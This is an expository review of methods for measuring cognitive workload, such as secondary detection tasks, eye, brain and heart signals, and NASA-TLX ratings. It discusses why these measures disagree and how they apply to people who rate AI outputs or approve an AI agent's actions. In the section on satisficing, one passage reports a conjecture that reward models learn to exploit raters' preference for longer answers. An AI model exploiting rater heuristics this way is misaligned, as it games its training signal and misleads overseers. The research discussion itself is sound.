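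*Detection Response Task (DRT) Evaluation for Driver Distraction Measurement Application* (Ranney, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014) tested the method on 48 people in two stationary cars. One car was part of a driving simulator. In the other, people sat behind the wheel without driving, which is closer to desk work. Participants did the DRT while they repeated each digit they heard, repeated the digit before it, or tuned a radio. In both cars, tuning the radio impaired their responses most and repeating the current digit impaired them least. People who were not driving caught nearly every signal, so only their response times were informative. Two minutes of data per task worked best, though slightly less may be enough when people are not driving.

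One medical comparison takes four minutes, so half of it supplies two minutes of DRT data. A programmer who approves each of an agent's actions in five seconds would have to make about 24 decisions to supply as much. The DRT could therefore measure the average load of his approvals, but not the load of each one.

### Does a slow response mean high load?

The method assumes that the two tasks compete only for mental capacity. If the signal is a light, a rater may respond slowly because her eyes are on the text, however easy the text is. Ranney and colleagues found signs of this when people tuned the radio, which they had to look at, while watching for a light in a fixed place. *Design and validation of a simulated multitasking environment*, a study of the work of infantry squad leaders, avoids this conflict by using a vibration on the forearm as the signal. The tasks can also compete for the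 hands. ISO advises caution with any task that requires one or more key presses a second, so the DRT suits a rater who clicks on the better answer but not one who is typing out her reasons.

A simple button press may also demand too little thought to compete with the main task. *A Clinical Paradigm for Listening Effort Assessment in Middle-Aged Listeners* describes research in which people listened to speech in noise. When they only had to press a button when they saw a red rectangle, their responses showed little or no effect of listening effort. Judging the meaning of words was a more sensitive task, but it would disturb a rater far more than a buzz on the arm.

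The second assumption is that people do the main task as well as they would without the extra one. If the rater concentrates on the buzzer and reads less carefully, her responses stay fast and her load seems low. Researchers can tell people which task comes first, but they may still do the main task less well. In an experiment by Stojmenova and Sodnik, drivers repeated digits from memory with and without the DRT. With the DRT, their pupils were no wider and their accuracy did not fall significantly, but they took significantly longer on the digit task and drove at a less steady speed.

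The disturbance could well be worse for reading. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would have to press the button about every 16 words. In research on learning, *Development and Validation of Two Instruments* lists disruption as the most obvious disadvantage of secondary tasks, and *Measuring Cognitive Load in Embodied Learning Settings* reports that some of these tasks may harm learning from text more than learning from text with pictures. Raters mostly judge text. An employer could check for harm by comparing how many seeded errors people catch with the buzzer on and off.

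Even if both assumptions hold, the DRT measures the capacity a person is using, which may be less than the task demands. When the rater starts to skim late in the afternoon, her responses to the buzzer may well become faster. Vogl and colleagues explain that a data-limited task competes very little with a second task, so the same could happen there. For example, a rater who cannot check a citation may stop trying and respond quickly to the buzzer during the item she is most likely to get wrong.

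Slow responses can also result from having too little to do. Biondi (2024) reports in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment* that he and his coauthors found slower DRT responses when cars partly drove themselves, and concluded that the drivers had become less vigilant. Other researchers found the same slowing but concluded that automation had increased the drivers' workload. *Underload on the Road* reports that drivers of partly automated cars responded even more slowly in the second half of a session. This suggests that their attention faded, since supervising the car presumably did not become harder. Because response times alone cannot show whether someone has too little work or too much, an employer would need further evidence, such as a questionnaire or a recording of brain activity, before changing the workload of a person who watches a fleet of vehicles.

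A fast response to a secondary task also doesn't show that someone is looking in the right place. ISO gives the example of a driver who watches a pedestrian for several seconds, which takes little thought but makes a crash much more likely. Similarly, a reviewer with plenty of spare capacity can miss a fault because she never opened the file that contains it.

### How reliable are body signals?

Sensors require no button presses, so they disturb the work less. But many things besides load affect the body. In *Multimodal Behavioral and Physiological Signals as Indicators of Cognitive Load*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues name engagement, fatigue, stress and a person's surroundings, and conclude that no single signal is enough to measure load.

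It is hard to give a typical accuracy for any of these signals. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* (Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 experiments that measured the load of using software, but few of them reported how closely a measure matched any other. The review therefore treated a method as valid if it gave similar results across studies and generally agreed with other measures. This is some evidence that the signals change in the expected direction, but it doesn't show how large the changes are or how often a signal would correctly indicate one person's load.

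| Signal | Usual change as load rises | Other causes of the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil width | Wider | A darker screen or room, stress |
| Blinks | Fewer | Anything that requires close looking |
| Fixations (pauses of the eye) | Longer and more frequent | Small print, unfamiliar words, a crowded layout |
| Theta waves at the front of the brain | Stronger | Drowsiness, eye movements |
| Alpha waves at the back of the brain | Usually weaker | Opening the eyes, more to look at |
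| Heart rate | Faster | Movement, speech, stress, coffee |
| Heart rate variability | Lower | Stress, movement, time of day |
| Skin conductance | Higher | Heat, stress |
| Blood oxygen at the front of the brain | Higher | Movement, blood flow in the scalp |

### Eyes

The autonomic nervous system, which regulates the body without conscious control, widens the pupils when a person is alert or working hard, so people cannot easily fake the signal. However, the pupils do not keep widening as a task gets harder. *Pupillometry and Brain Dynamics for Cognitive Load in Working Memory* (Farrukh, Pradeep and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the pupils widened as people had to remember more digits, but generally only until they reached the limit of their memory. Narrower pupils could mean that the rater finds an item easy or has given up on it.

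Light is a bigger problem, because it changes pupil size much more than thought does. If one answer appears on a white background and the next on a dark one, the rater's pupils will widen even if the second answer is easier. Researchers in a laboratory can keep the brightness of the room and screen constant, but a rater who works near a window on documents with different layouts can't.

Blinks are easier to record but hard to interpret over a long shift, because people tend to blink less while they read something demanding and more as they get tired. Late in the shift, the two effects may cancel out.

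Fixations are pauses, lasting from about 200 ms to several seconds, in which the eye rests on one spot. Darejeh and colleagues found that people made longer and more frequent fixations when tasks were complex or an interface was hard to use. Golrang and Sharma (2026), in *RTMS*, cite similar findings from programming, where short fixations suggest that the code is familiar. But a long look at a dosage could mean that the rater is confused or being careful. When people reviewed an AI agent's code, neither gaze nor heart signals showed whether they were reviewing carefully. A more modest use of eye tracking is to check whether a reviewer looked at the relevant line at all.

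### Brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers divide the signal by frequency into bands, including theta (about 4 to 8 cycles a second) and alpha (about 8 to 12). They generally agree that theta at the front of the head becomes stronger as people hold more in mind.

Darejeh and colleagues state that alpha activity in the EEG increases with task difficulty, but Stojmenova and Sodnik state that it falls, as do Farrukh and colleagues. Both may be right, depending on the task. Alpha activity usually weakens when people take in what they see, but it can strengthen when they ignore what they see to concentrate on something in memory. A rater who reads a sentence and then works through a calculation in her head does both within a minute, so her alpha activity could fall and then rise.

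Alpha also strengthens when people relax. Biondi describes a study of automated driving in which stronger alpha accompanied slow DRT responses, and the researchers concluded that the drivers were drowsy. This combination could help separate boredom from overload, although Stojmenova and Sodnik doubt that EEG can detect underload. Blinks, speech and tense face or neck muscles also produce voltages, often larger than the brain's, so researchers have to discard or clean parts of the recording.

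Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures blood oxygen in the brain by shining light through the scalp and detecting how much comes back. Busy areas of the brain receive more oxygen-rich blood, which absorbs the light differently. In the studies that Darejeh and colleagues reviewed, fNIRS distinguished easier from harder tasks in virtual reality, on touchscreens and in games, but those studies did not check it against another measure of load. fNIRS is also slow, because blood flow takes several seconds to respond, and by then the programmer has already clicked "allow".

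### Heart and skin

One branch of the autonomic nervous system speeds up the heart and another slows it down. Their interplay makes the time between beats vary slightly, an effect called heart rate variability. Under strain the balance shifts, and the heart beats faster and more evenly.

Stojmenova and Sodnik cite an experiment by Mehler and colleagues in which heart rate rose even during an easy task, while heart rate variability changed only during harder ones. They add that neither measure is better in general, because the results depend on the setting and the kind of work. *Estimate the Cognitive Load Using Electrocardiographic Measure* (2025), a recording protocol for people who work with an AI system, also uses heart signals to distinguish levels of task difficulty.

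Stress affects heart rate variability in the same way as cognitive load, so a rater who has just read a disturbing answer may show the same change as one who has just read a difficult answer. Golrang and Sharma use heart rate variability to measure stress and the pupils to measure load, whereas other researchers use heart rate variability to measure load. Talking also affects the heart because it changes the rater's breathing.

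Skin conductance rises with sweat. Its slowly changing background level depends largely on temperature. Brief rises reflect nervous activity linked to emotion or thought, but stress activates the same sweat glands. Stojmenova and Sodnik found no study that relied on skin conductance alone to measure drivers' load.

### New people and new tasks

Since each signal is ambiguous, researchers often train a program to recognise load from many features at once. They train it on recordings from easy and hard tasks, then test it on recordings not used in training. The result depends heavily on how they choose the test recordings. If they test it on a few trials from every person and train it on the rest, the program has already learned how each person's body behaves. An employer needs to know how it performs on a new rater, so the researchers have to test it on people whose recordings were all excluded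 from training.

One rater's pupils might widen from 3.5 to 3.8 millimetres under load, and her colleague's from 4.2 to 4.5. A program trained on the first rater to classify anything above 3.65 as "high load" would classify the colleague as always overloaded. Measuring each person against their own baseline solves this problem, but it does not help if different signals are informative in different people. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira and colleagues in which younger and older adults did two visual puzzles. EEG was a better predictor of load in the older group than in the younger, and breathing rate was a less important one. Skin conductance was seldom useful in the younger group and never in the older. A program trained on students could therefore fail on older staff.

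Farrukh and colleagues show that an accuracy figure can be misleading. They used recordings of 64 people who heard 5, 9 or 13 digits and either just listened or had to remember them. With EEG from a single electrode, their best program told listening from remembering in 72.3% of cases during cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train on one part of the data and check on another. On separate test data from the same task, its accuracy was 57.3%, not far above a coin toss.

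The study's most accurate program for pupil data scored 66.7%, but a program that always gave the same answer would score the same if two-thirds of the trials were of one kind. Such a program would also get exactly the same two F1 scores, 0.53 and 0.40, which take account of how well a program recognises each kind of trial.

In contrast, the EEG program was 99.8% accurate at telling whether people were remembering five, nine or thirteen digits. Farrukh and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the data or had access to information it should not have had, and they advise caution until someone repeats the test across people. One likely cause is the length of the recordings, which lasted 8 seconds for five digits, 18 for nine and 26 for thirteen. The researchers padded the shorter recordings to make them all the same length, so the program could have identified the load from the amount of padding,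 without using brain activity.

Something similar could happen in oversight. Suppose a developer trains a program on raters who compare short answers and then long ones. The program might learn to recognise the eye movements of people reading long texts, and then report high load whenever a rater reads a long but easy answer. To check for this, the developer would have to test it on long easy items and short hard ones.

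Golrang and Sharma asked 120 students to find faults in a Python program and gave some of them hints when pupil measurements suggested high load, when heart signals suggested stress, or when either did. They set a separate threshold for each student. All three groups did better than students who got no hints, and the group in which either signal could trigger a hint improved most. The study shows that a system can respond to such signals while people work on code. It does not prove that the hints came at the right moments, because hints at random times might have helped as much. The group that improved most may also have received more hints.

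### Beside an ordinary screen

Zhou and colleagues consider secondary tasks unworkable outside the laboratory. They are surely right about constant use, because the DRT would require about 3,600 button presses over the rater's afternoon of 60 comparisons. Occasional samples are more realistic. The equipment is cheap, and Stojmenova and Sodnik point to published instructions for building it. An employer choosing between two review screens could have a few dozen people try each for several minutes with the buzzer on. This might reveal a difference in load that doesn't show up in accuracy. In an experiment that Zhou and colleagues cite, animated graphics in test questions increased load, as measured by a secondary task, but did not significantly affect students' success on the test.

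The psychomotor vigilance task, which Biondi also describes, may be a better choice for measuring fatigue. People do nothing but respond to signals that come every 2 to 10 seconds, usually for ten minutes. A rater could do it before and after a shift, so it wouldn't interrupt her reading. It would show whether she had become sleepy or less alert, but not which items had been demanding.

EEG and fNIRS are much harder to use outside the laboratory. Darejeh and colleagues describe brain measures as intrusive, slow to set up, complex to analyse and unsuitable for routine use. A camera below the screen can track a rater's eyes without touching her, and a wristband can record her pulse. Both are practical at a desk, but she would move, talk, drink coffee and adjust her screen, so a single reading would mean little. It would make more sense to compare her averages over many similar items at the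 same time of day.

The computer can record mouse movements at almost no cost. Whether they increase or decrease under load depends on the job, according to Darejeh and colleagues. Unnecessary movements tend to decrease, while those that help to solve the task may increase. For example, a rater who idly circles the pointer may stop when an answer gets difficult, whereas a programmer may scroll back and forth more as he tries to follow a change. Before relying on the mouse alone, an employer would have to establish the pattern for each kind of work, for instance by recording mouse movements and DRT responses together in a short trial.

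## Why do workload measures disagree?

Workload measures recorded at the same time often disagree. If cognitive load is a single state, a harder batch of reviews should raise the questionnaire score, slow responses to a buzzer and change heart signals, but often these changes don't all occur together. People who score high on one measure should also tend to score high on the others, but often they don't.

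In one study, 81 people checked control settings, watched gauges for changes, and operated controls in a simulated nuclear power plant control room. They gave watching the gauges the highest NASA-TLX scores, and blood oxygen at the front of the brain was also highest during that task. However, their EEG suggested that it was the least demanding of the three, while their heartbeat and the speed of blood flow in the brain suggested that checking the settings was the hardest. If a plant used only one of these sensors to decide which task to make easier, its choice could depend on the sensor.

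*What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) discusses four sets of simulations, including work in nuclear control rooms and with unmanned vehicles. Harder work always raised people's workload ratings and changed at least one physiological signal, but the pattern of signals differed between settings.

### Better performance, higher ratings

*The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance* (Yeh and Wickens, 1984) reports three experiments, with 15, 15 and 14 students, on when workload ratings and performance diverge. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting cursor on target, or memorised short strings such as "A26" and pressed a key when one appeared, or did both at once. They rated each task's workload as a multiple of a standard task's.

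In one version of the steering task, a tone sounded whenever the cursor left a narrow window. The average steering error fell from 0.259 without the window to 0.225 with it, but the workload rating rose from 1.72 to 2.49. The students probably tried harder, which improved their steering but also felt like more work. The same could happen to a reviewer who stops skimming and reads every line of a code change. An employer who picked whichever of two review screens had the lower workload ratings might get the one that encourages skimming.

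Ratings also depend heavily on how many things a person has to do. In the third experiment, the average error was 0.153 when students steered a single cursor in two directions. Splitting the cursor into two, one for each direction, raised the error to 0.229. Keeping the single cursor and adding an easy memory task raised it only to 0.171 and slowed the memory responses by about 60 ms. Yet the students rated the two-cursor task and the single-cursor task with the memory task almost the same, at 1.63 and 1.65.

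Yeh and Wickens attribute the disagreement to limits on what people can report. In their account, people can describe only what passes through working memory. Coordinating two tasks keeps working memory busy, while more automatic processes leave little trace there. They therefore predicted that demands on perception and thought would affect ratings more than the demands of carrying out a response. Only one comparison supported this prediction, and the others went the opposite way. A separate analysis did not confirm that the steering tasks made the intended kinds of demand, so the comparisons were not a clean test. There is better evidence that the measures disagree than there is for this explanation.

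In a later paper, Wickens and Yeh (1988), in *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, describe three situations in which the two measures diverge:

- People put in more effort and do better, but report more load.
- They have to divide working memory between several tasks or several items on a screen, which raises ratings more than it harms performance.
- Two tasks compete for the same mental resources, which harms performance more than it raises ratings.

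The last of these is the most worrying for oversight, because an overseer who reads an agent's log and a text chat together may do the review much worse without feeling much busier. However, the evidence comes from experiments in which students used joysticks, and none of them had to judge a long text.

### Associations, insensitivities and dissociations

*Whither Workload?* (Hancock, 2017) classifies results by how a measure changes when the work gets harder. A change in the expected direction is an association, no change is an insensitivity, and a change in the opposite direction is a dissociation. Hancock and Matthews returned to this classification in a later paper.

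Suppose four people review code changes that contain 20 seeded errors. Each of them catches 15 and has a NASA-TLX score of 45. Then the code changes double in length:

- Ana catches 11 errors and her score rises to 65. Both measures show an association.
- Ben also catches 11, but his score stays at 45. His rating is insensitive, perhaps because he has no idea that he is missing more.
- Chloe still catches 15, while her score rises to 65. Here performance is the insensitive measure, because she keeps up by working harder.
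- Dan catches 8 and his score falls to 30. He has started to skim, so his rating shows a dissociation.

An employer who looked only at the ratings would worry about Ana and Chloe and think Dan had plenty of time. One who looked only at the errors would miss that Chloe may not be able to keep up her effort for long.

Workload measures can disagree even when none of them has failed. Hancock notes that people can absorb moderate increases in demand without any visible change. The measures also cover different lengths of time. A response to a buzzer reflects a few seconds, while a questionnaire may cover an hour, so the two can disagree because they describe different parts of the job. Hancock also suspects that measures agree less often than published studies suggest, because researchers and journal editors prefer consistent results and tend to leave out the rest.

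### Many measures of the same people

Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues compared workload measures directly in *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (2015). They asked 150 people to operate a simulated unmanned ground vehicle in four scenarios. Participants looked for threatening people in a video, watched a map for changes in its icons, or did both. The researchers recorded EEG, heart signals, eye movements, and blood flow and blood oxygen in the brain, and asked participants to rate their workload.

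The individual measures were reliable. The length of eye fixations and an index based on EEG distinguished doing one task from doing two. Several other measures distinguished the video task from the map task but were less useful for telling one task from two. The researchers then looked for a general workload factor, a common source that would make the measures rise and fall together across people, and found none. Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues (2014), in *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial*, also found no general factor among body signals, but several separate factors, each connected with a single bodily system.

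This is strong evidence against substituting one measure for another when comparing people, but weaker evidence about changes within one person. People's heart signals differ for reasons such as fitness, which could hide a common response to load. When Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues analysed how measures changed from low to high workload, the changes in heart rate variability and in blood oxygen at the front of the brain were correlated, which they interpreted as a sign of effort. Comparing one rater's measurements at different workloads may therefore reveal some agreement between measures that comparing raters would miss.

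Ratings are often a poor guide to performance too. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock list ten correlations between total NASA-TLX scores and performance, from seven samples of 101 to 342 people. If load harms performance, these correlations should be clearly negative, but only four were. The strongest was −0.35, so the scores accounted for about 12% of the differences in performance. The table gives five of the ten and the correlations for two of the questionnaire's scales.

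| What people did well or badly | People | Total workload | Performance scale (high = poor) | Effort scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting signals by eye or ear, 12 minutes | 342 | −0.01 | −0.42 | 0.23 |
| Detecting signals by eye or ear, end of 36 minutes | 187 | −0.12 | −0.37 | 0.24 |
| Detecting signals that require thought, end of 36 minutes | 101 | −0.31 | −0.45 | 0.32 |
| Noticing changes on a map | 150 | −0.23 | −0.23 | 0.01 |
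| Noticing threats in a video | 150 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.01 |

The top row is especially relevant to people who watch for faults, because its measure of performance is sensitivity (d′). Total workload did not predict sensitivity, but people who reported more effort did somewhat better, and people who thought they had done badly usually had. A high mark on either scale raises the total score, so the two effects probably partly cancel out. An employer who reports only the total would lose the more useful information in the separate scales.

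### One state, several states, or only a label?

One possible explanation is that the measures are not good enough. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock cite a driving simulator experiment by Melman and colleagues, in which people reported less effort on wider lanes even though they drove considerably faster. They may have rated the road rather than their own effort. Researchers usually compare a person's heart rate with its resting level, but they rarely use a person's rating of a trivial task as a baseline for their other ratings. Doing so might help.

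Matthews, De Winter and Hancock doubt that better measurement would make workload measures agree. They imagine a future in which people can observe their own minds expertly, and researchers can record brain activity in detail and measure exactly how people divide their capacity. Even then, they would not expect the measures to be interchangeable, because a person's judgment of her own state, her body's response and her use of capacity are different things. This thought experiment is not proof, and they accept that future methods might reveal a single state. But the 2015 results favour their view, because those measures were reliable and still did not agree.

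Another explanation, close to the one Babaei and colleagues lean towards, is that "workload" is only a useful label. It draws on the statistician David Hand's distinction between two kinds of measurement. In *representational* measurement, numbers stand for a property that exists in the world, such as mass. In *operational* measurement, the procedure defines the quantity, which is useful for what it predicts. For instance, a quality-of-life score that combines health, friendships and satisfaction at work might help predict the risk of suicide even if the three have no common source.

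De Winter applied this idea to the NASA-TLX in 2014. In his view, workload as measured by the questionnaire is only how people fill in the form and how the researcher processes their answers. Measures can then disagree because each could change for a different reason. If an instructor tells a driver to go faster, her ratings, skin conductance and response times may all rise, but there is no need to assume that a hidden state lies behind them. The concept of workload might eventually fade away without being refuted, as "level of aspiration" did after filling psychology journals around 1940. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock quote the psychologist Paul Meehl on that earlier concept.

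Nobody knows when the predictions of a purely operational measure will stop working. Suppose an employer finds that NASA-TLX scores above 60 go with more missed faults on one review screen. If he then adds spoken alerts, he needs a theory to predict whether the same limit will apply. Under a theory with a single pool of capacity, he would expect the alerts to add to the load like any other demand. Under Wickens's model, he would expect them to interfere less with reading than written alerts do. Without a theory, he has to collect new data every time the tool changes.

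The remaining explanation is that "workload" refers to several real states. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock suggest that ratings mainly reflect how people judge and manage themselves. A worker may think he is doing his duty when his load is moderate, slacking when it is low, and being exploited by his employer when it is high. In three samples, people with higher NASA-TLX scores felt more threatened by the task (correlations of 0.30 to 0.45) and less in control of it (−0.29 to −0.37). In two of those samples, the scores were unrelated to performance.

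If that is right, ratings may predict burnout or dissatisfaction better than they predict missed faults, which the three researchers propose studying in future work. However, the same people answered both sets of questions, so some of the correlation could come from how they fill in questionnaires, such as a tendency to choose high numbers.

### Did the NASA-TLX spread on merit?

De Winter also asked why the NASA-TLX had become so dominant. He tracked how often the names of workload questionnaires appeared in the literature, and found that mentions of the NASA-TLX grew explosively, mentions of SWAT grew modestly, and many other questionnaires were used only briefly. He attributed the NASA-TLX's success to the "Matthew effect", in which researchers cite a well-known questionnaire because others have already cited it. NASA's reputation probably helps too. He found no sign that researchers had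 gradually corrected the questionnaire to make it more valid.

His critics mostly attacked the operational view. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock report that De Waard and Lewis-Evans called it undesirable and argued in their reply that self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload. Matthews and his coauthors also describe the objection, which they connect with a reply by Eichinger and Bengler, that operationalism confuses what researchers measure with how they measure it. Dekker called operationalism an "ethical cop-out". The defence is that it describes how researchers actually use the word "workload", whether or not they should use it that way.

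Even if the NASA-TLX became popular without proof that it is valid, it could still be valid. Its popularity also gives researchers more studies to compare with. The weak correlations with performance are a stronger objection, because De Winter would judge a measure by how well it predicts. But Matthews, De Winter and Hancock credit workload assessment with improving the design of aircraft systems. A questionnaire can help to compare two cockpits even if it does little to predict which pilot will make a mistake.

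### Matching the measure to the outcome

Under current standards for psychological tests, a measure can be valid for one use and not for another. An employer who worries about missed errors needs evidence that reviewers miss more of them when the measure is high. A developer who worries about unstable labels needs evidence that raters contradict their own earlier labels more often when it is high. A measure could predict only one of these problems, or it could predict complaints about the job but neither problem.

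Several measures together may work better than any one. Among the 150 operators of the simulated ground vehicle, four questionnaire scores and three body signals together explained 40% of the variation in how well people noticed changes on the map. Adding the body signals to the questionnaires explained 8 percentage points more than the questionnaires alone, and adding the questionnaires to the body signals explained 20 points more than the body signals alone. The predictions would probably be less accurate for people outside the study.

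None of the body signals was related to how well the same operators noticed threats in the video. An employer who has validated a heart signal for code review therefore cannot assume it will work for someone watching a fleet of vehicles. It is also clearer to report that "NASA-TLX scores rose by eight points" or "responses to the buzzer slowed by 100 ms" than that "load rose", because another measure taken the same afternoon might have fallen.

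## What has been measured in people who label and compare AI outputs?

Few studies have directly measured the cognitive load of rating work. Most of these use a version of the NASA-TLX, and some cover related tasks, such as labelling emotions in human-written text. Many more studies record only how long raters take or how often they agree, which doesn't measure load directly.

### Eleven labels or thirty

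Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested how the number of available labels affects raters. They recruited three groups of 29 people online to label the emotions in Reddit comments. Each person labelled 50 comments and could choose as many labels as applied. One group had 11 labels, such as "anger" and "joy". Another had 30, including finer ones such as "annoyance". For each comment shown to the third group, GPT-4 first removed the labels that clearly did not fit, which was more than 70% of the 30.

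| | 11 labels | 30 labels | 30 labels, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per comment | 18.0 s | 25.0 s | 17.4 s |
| Comments for which raters felt restricted by the labels | 33.5% | 11.6% | 13.9% |
| Confidence (out of 7) | 5.72 | 6.17 | 6.31 |
| Overlap between two raters' labels (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

At the end, raters answered four questions adapted from the NASA-TLX, on mental demand, confidence, effort and frustration. Niu and colleagues report that the list of 30 was significantly more mentally demanding than the list of 11, but effort and frustration did not differ significantly. The evidence of higher load therefore comes from one question, and their chart uses p < 0.1 as its threshold for significance, which is looser than the usual 0.05. Each rater also used only one kind of list, so they had nothing to compare it with. Babaei and colleagues' typing experiment had the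 same weakness.

The short list made the work quicker and apparently less demanding, but for a third of the comments raters wanted a word that wasn't on it. A rater who sees annoyance has to label it anger, and a model trained on her labels will learn to label annoyance as anger too. An employer who looked only at load and time would pick the short list and get worse labels.

Filtering seems to avoid this trade-off. It kept 90% of the labels that raters with the full list had chosen, and raters felt restricted only slightly more often. However, people may not miss a label they have never seen, so the filter could steer them towards GPT-4's reading of a comment without them feeling restricted. That would be a serious problem if the labels were meant to test GPT-4.

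### Ranking, scoring and correcting

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *onPanda*, compared three ways of giving feedback on AI-written descriptions of images. Raters ranked four descriptions, edited one by hand, or used onPanda, the researchers' own tool, in which the rater corrects the first wrong word and the model rewrites everything after it. Three raters worked through 21 prompts and then rated each method from 0 to 10 on six scales adapted from the NASA-TLX.

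| Method | Load | Median time | Mean time | Prompts that yielded a usable description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking four descriptions | 5.4 | 336 s | 684 s | 52% |
| Editing by hand | 6.8 | 681 s | 711 s | 100% |
| Correcting the first error | 3.1 | 330 s | 516 s | 100% |

One rater found ranking mentally taxing because it meant holding a very long text in mind. This fits Yeh and Wickens's finding that people give high workload ratings when they have to keep track of several things at once. But three people are far too few for a firm conclusion, and each method used different software, which may explain some of the difference between methods.

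A draft from an AI system can also reduce load. In *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025), people wrote database queries and matching questions in plain English. They reported less load when a dedicated tool drafted both than when they worked by hand or with ChatGPT, and this was true on all five NASA-TLX scales used. One participant liked having something to revise, although the drafts were not always accurate.

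There is less evidence on whether comparing two answers is easier than scoring one. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about 10 seconds to score a caption and slightly less to choose between captions, even though choosing required about twice as much reading. They also found choosing more natural and less ambiguous. Comparison may well be easier when the texts are short, but when each answer is several pages long, the extra reading could cancel the advantage.

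The comparison format that people find easiest may not produce the best AI agent. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes ten sessions in which experts compared AI agents' behaviours two at a time for 21 minutes and in larger groups for another 21 minutes. The experts rated pairwise comparison as easier to use but groupwise comparison as more efficient and useful. In seven of the ten sessions, groupwise comparison produced the better agent.

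Small samples make all these comparisons fragile. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people watched videos of an assistive robot and gave their preferences through a questionnaire, pairwise choices or free comments, then filled in the NASA-TLX. Average effort and frustration for the free comments fell below those for the questionnaire when just one participant was left out.

### Reasons and long answers

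Asking raters for reasons seems to add little time when the reading is already hard. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four raters read a source document, a difficult question and two long answers. The raters marked passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons for each, and chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for choosing the better answer alone.

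The extra 36 seconds is surprisingly little time, because a pair received about 10 marked passages and 40 ticked reasons on average, and nobody could add that many in 36 seconds after a full reading. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that raters who make a plain choice already work out their reasons silently. If so, marking passages mostly records thinking they would do anyway. But the researchers measured only time, and a minute of marking could still be more tiring than a minute of reading.

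In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a tool meant to make long answers easier to compare. It splits each answer into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. They asked 160 people online to do five comparisons with the tool and five without it. With the tool, participants agreed with earlier raters' preferences, taken from an existing dataset, 66.3% of the time, against 61.6% without it. They also took 18 seconds longer on average with the tool.

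Some participants said the tool saved them from comparing answers in their heads, while others found it distracting for simple comparisons. Shi and colleagues did not measure load, and they excluded short answers, so their experiment cannot show whether length itself raises load or lowers accuracy. To test this, researchers would have to give the same raters short and long answers of equal difficulty and ask about load after each batch.

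### Settling for an acceptable answer

When a task demands more effort than people are willing to give, they may settle for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. The psychologist Jon Krosnick described this behavior, called *satisficing*, in people who answer surveys. The medical rater who skims late in the afternoon and picks the tidier answer is satisficing. The usual signs are giving the same label many times in a row (straight-lining), choosing answers by their length or position, and contradicting oneself when an item is repeated, though each also has innocent explanations.

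Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, looked for straight-lining among three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 tweets during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches, and the researchers suspect that two of the students had gone on autopilot. But some runs occur by chance. If a rater gives label *i* to a proportion *pᵢ* of tweets that arrive in random order, then

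$$\text{average run} = \frac{1}{1 - \sum p_i^2}$$

The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. With that mix, a rater who considers every tweet would give the same label 1.6 times in a row on average. If the tweets were half negative and half neutral, the average would be 2.0. A change in the mix of tweets could therefore have produced much of the increase.

Choosing by position is easier to detect if the software places the answers at random. A rater who favors neither side will nearly always pick the left-hand answer between 22 and 38 times in 60 pairs. If she picks it 45 times, position is almost certainly affecting her choices.

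A preference for longer answers is harder to interpret, because a longer answer may be more informative. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that raters who are tired, or who find an answer hard to evaluate, may use the rule that longer is better, and that the reward model then learns to exploit this rule. This is a plausible conjecture, which an employer could test with pairs in which the longer answer is known to be no better.

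Repeated items would seem the best check, since a careless rater should contradict herself. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose monitoring raters in this way. In their model, a rater either treats a pair carefully or tosses a coin. Suppose she is careful a proportion *a* of the time, and prefers answer A with probability *p* when she is. The chance that she picks A is *q*, and if she sees the pair twice and judges it afresh each time:

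$$q = ap + \frac{1-a}{2}, \qquad \Pr(\text{same choice twice}) = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

A rater who is careful half the time and guesses otherwise (*a* = 0.5) repeats her choice 62.5% of the time on pairs in which A is clearly better (*p* = 1). So does a rater who is always careful (*a* = 1) but picks A only three times out of four (*p* = 0.75). Researchers therefore can't distinguish carelessness from a weak preference using repeats alone. They also can't detect a rater who always picks the longer answer, because she never contradicts herself.

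### When raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined how often raters are inconsistent in two public datasets. In the first, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person gave the same AI answer scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real opinion. In 14, they thought the rater had probably formed an opinion on the spot, and a different aspect of the answer had stood out each time. They attributed four cases to confusion or careless reading, and one to a genuine but unsettled view. These are interpretations, since nobody asked the raters what they were thinking.

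In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. For each rater, the researchers took all the requests on one theme, such as self-harm, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of an equally large random set of her ratings}}$$

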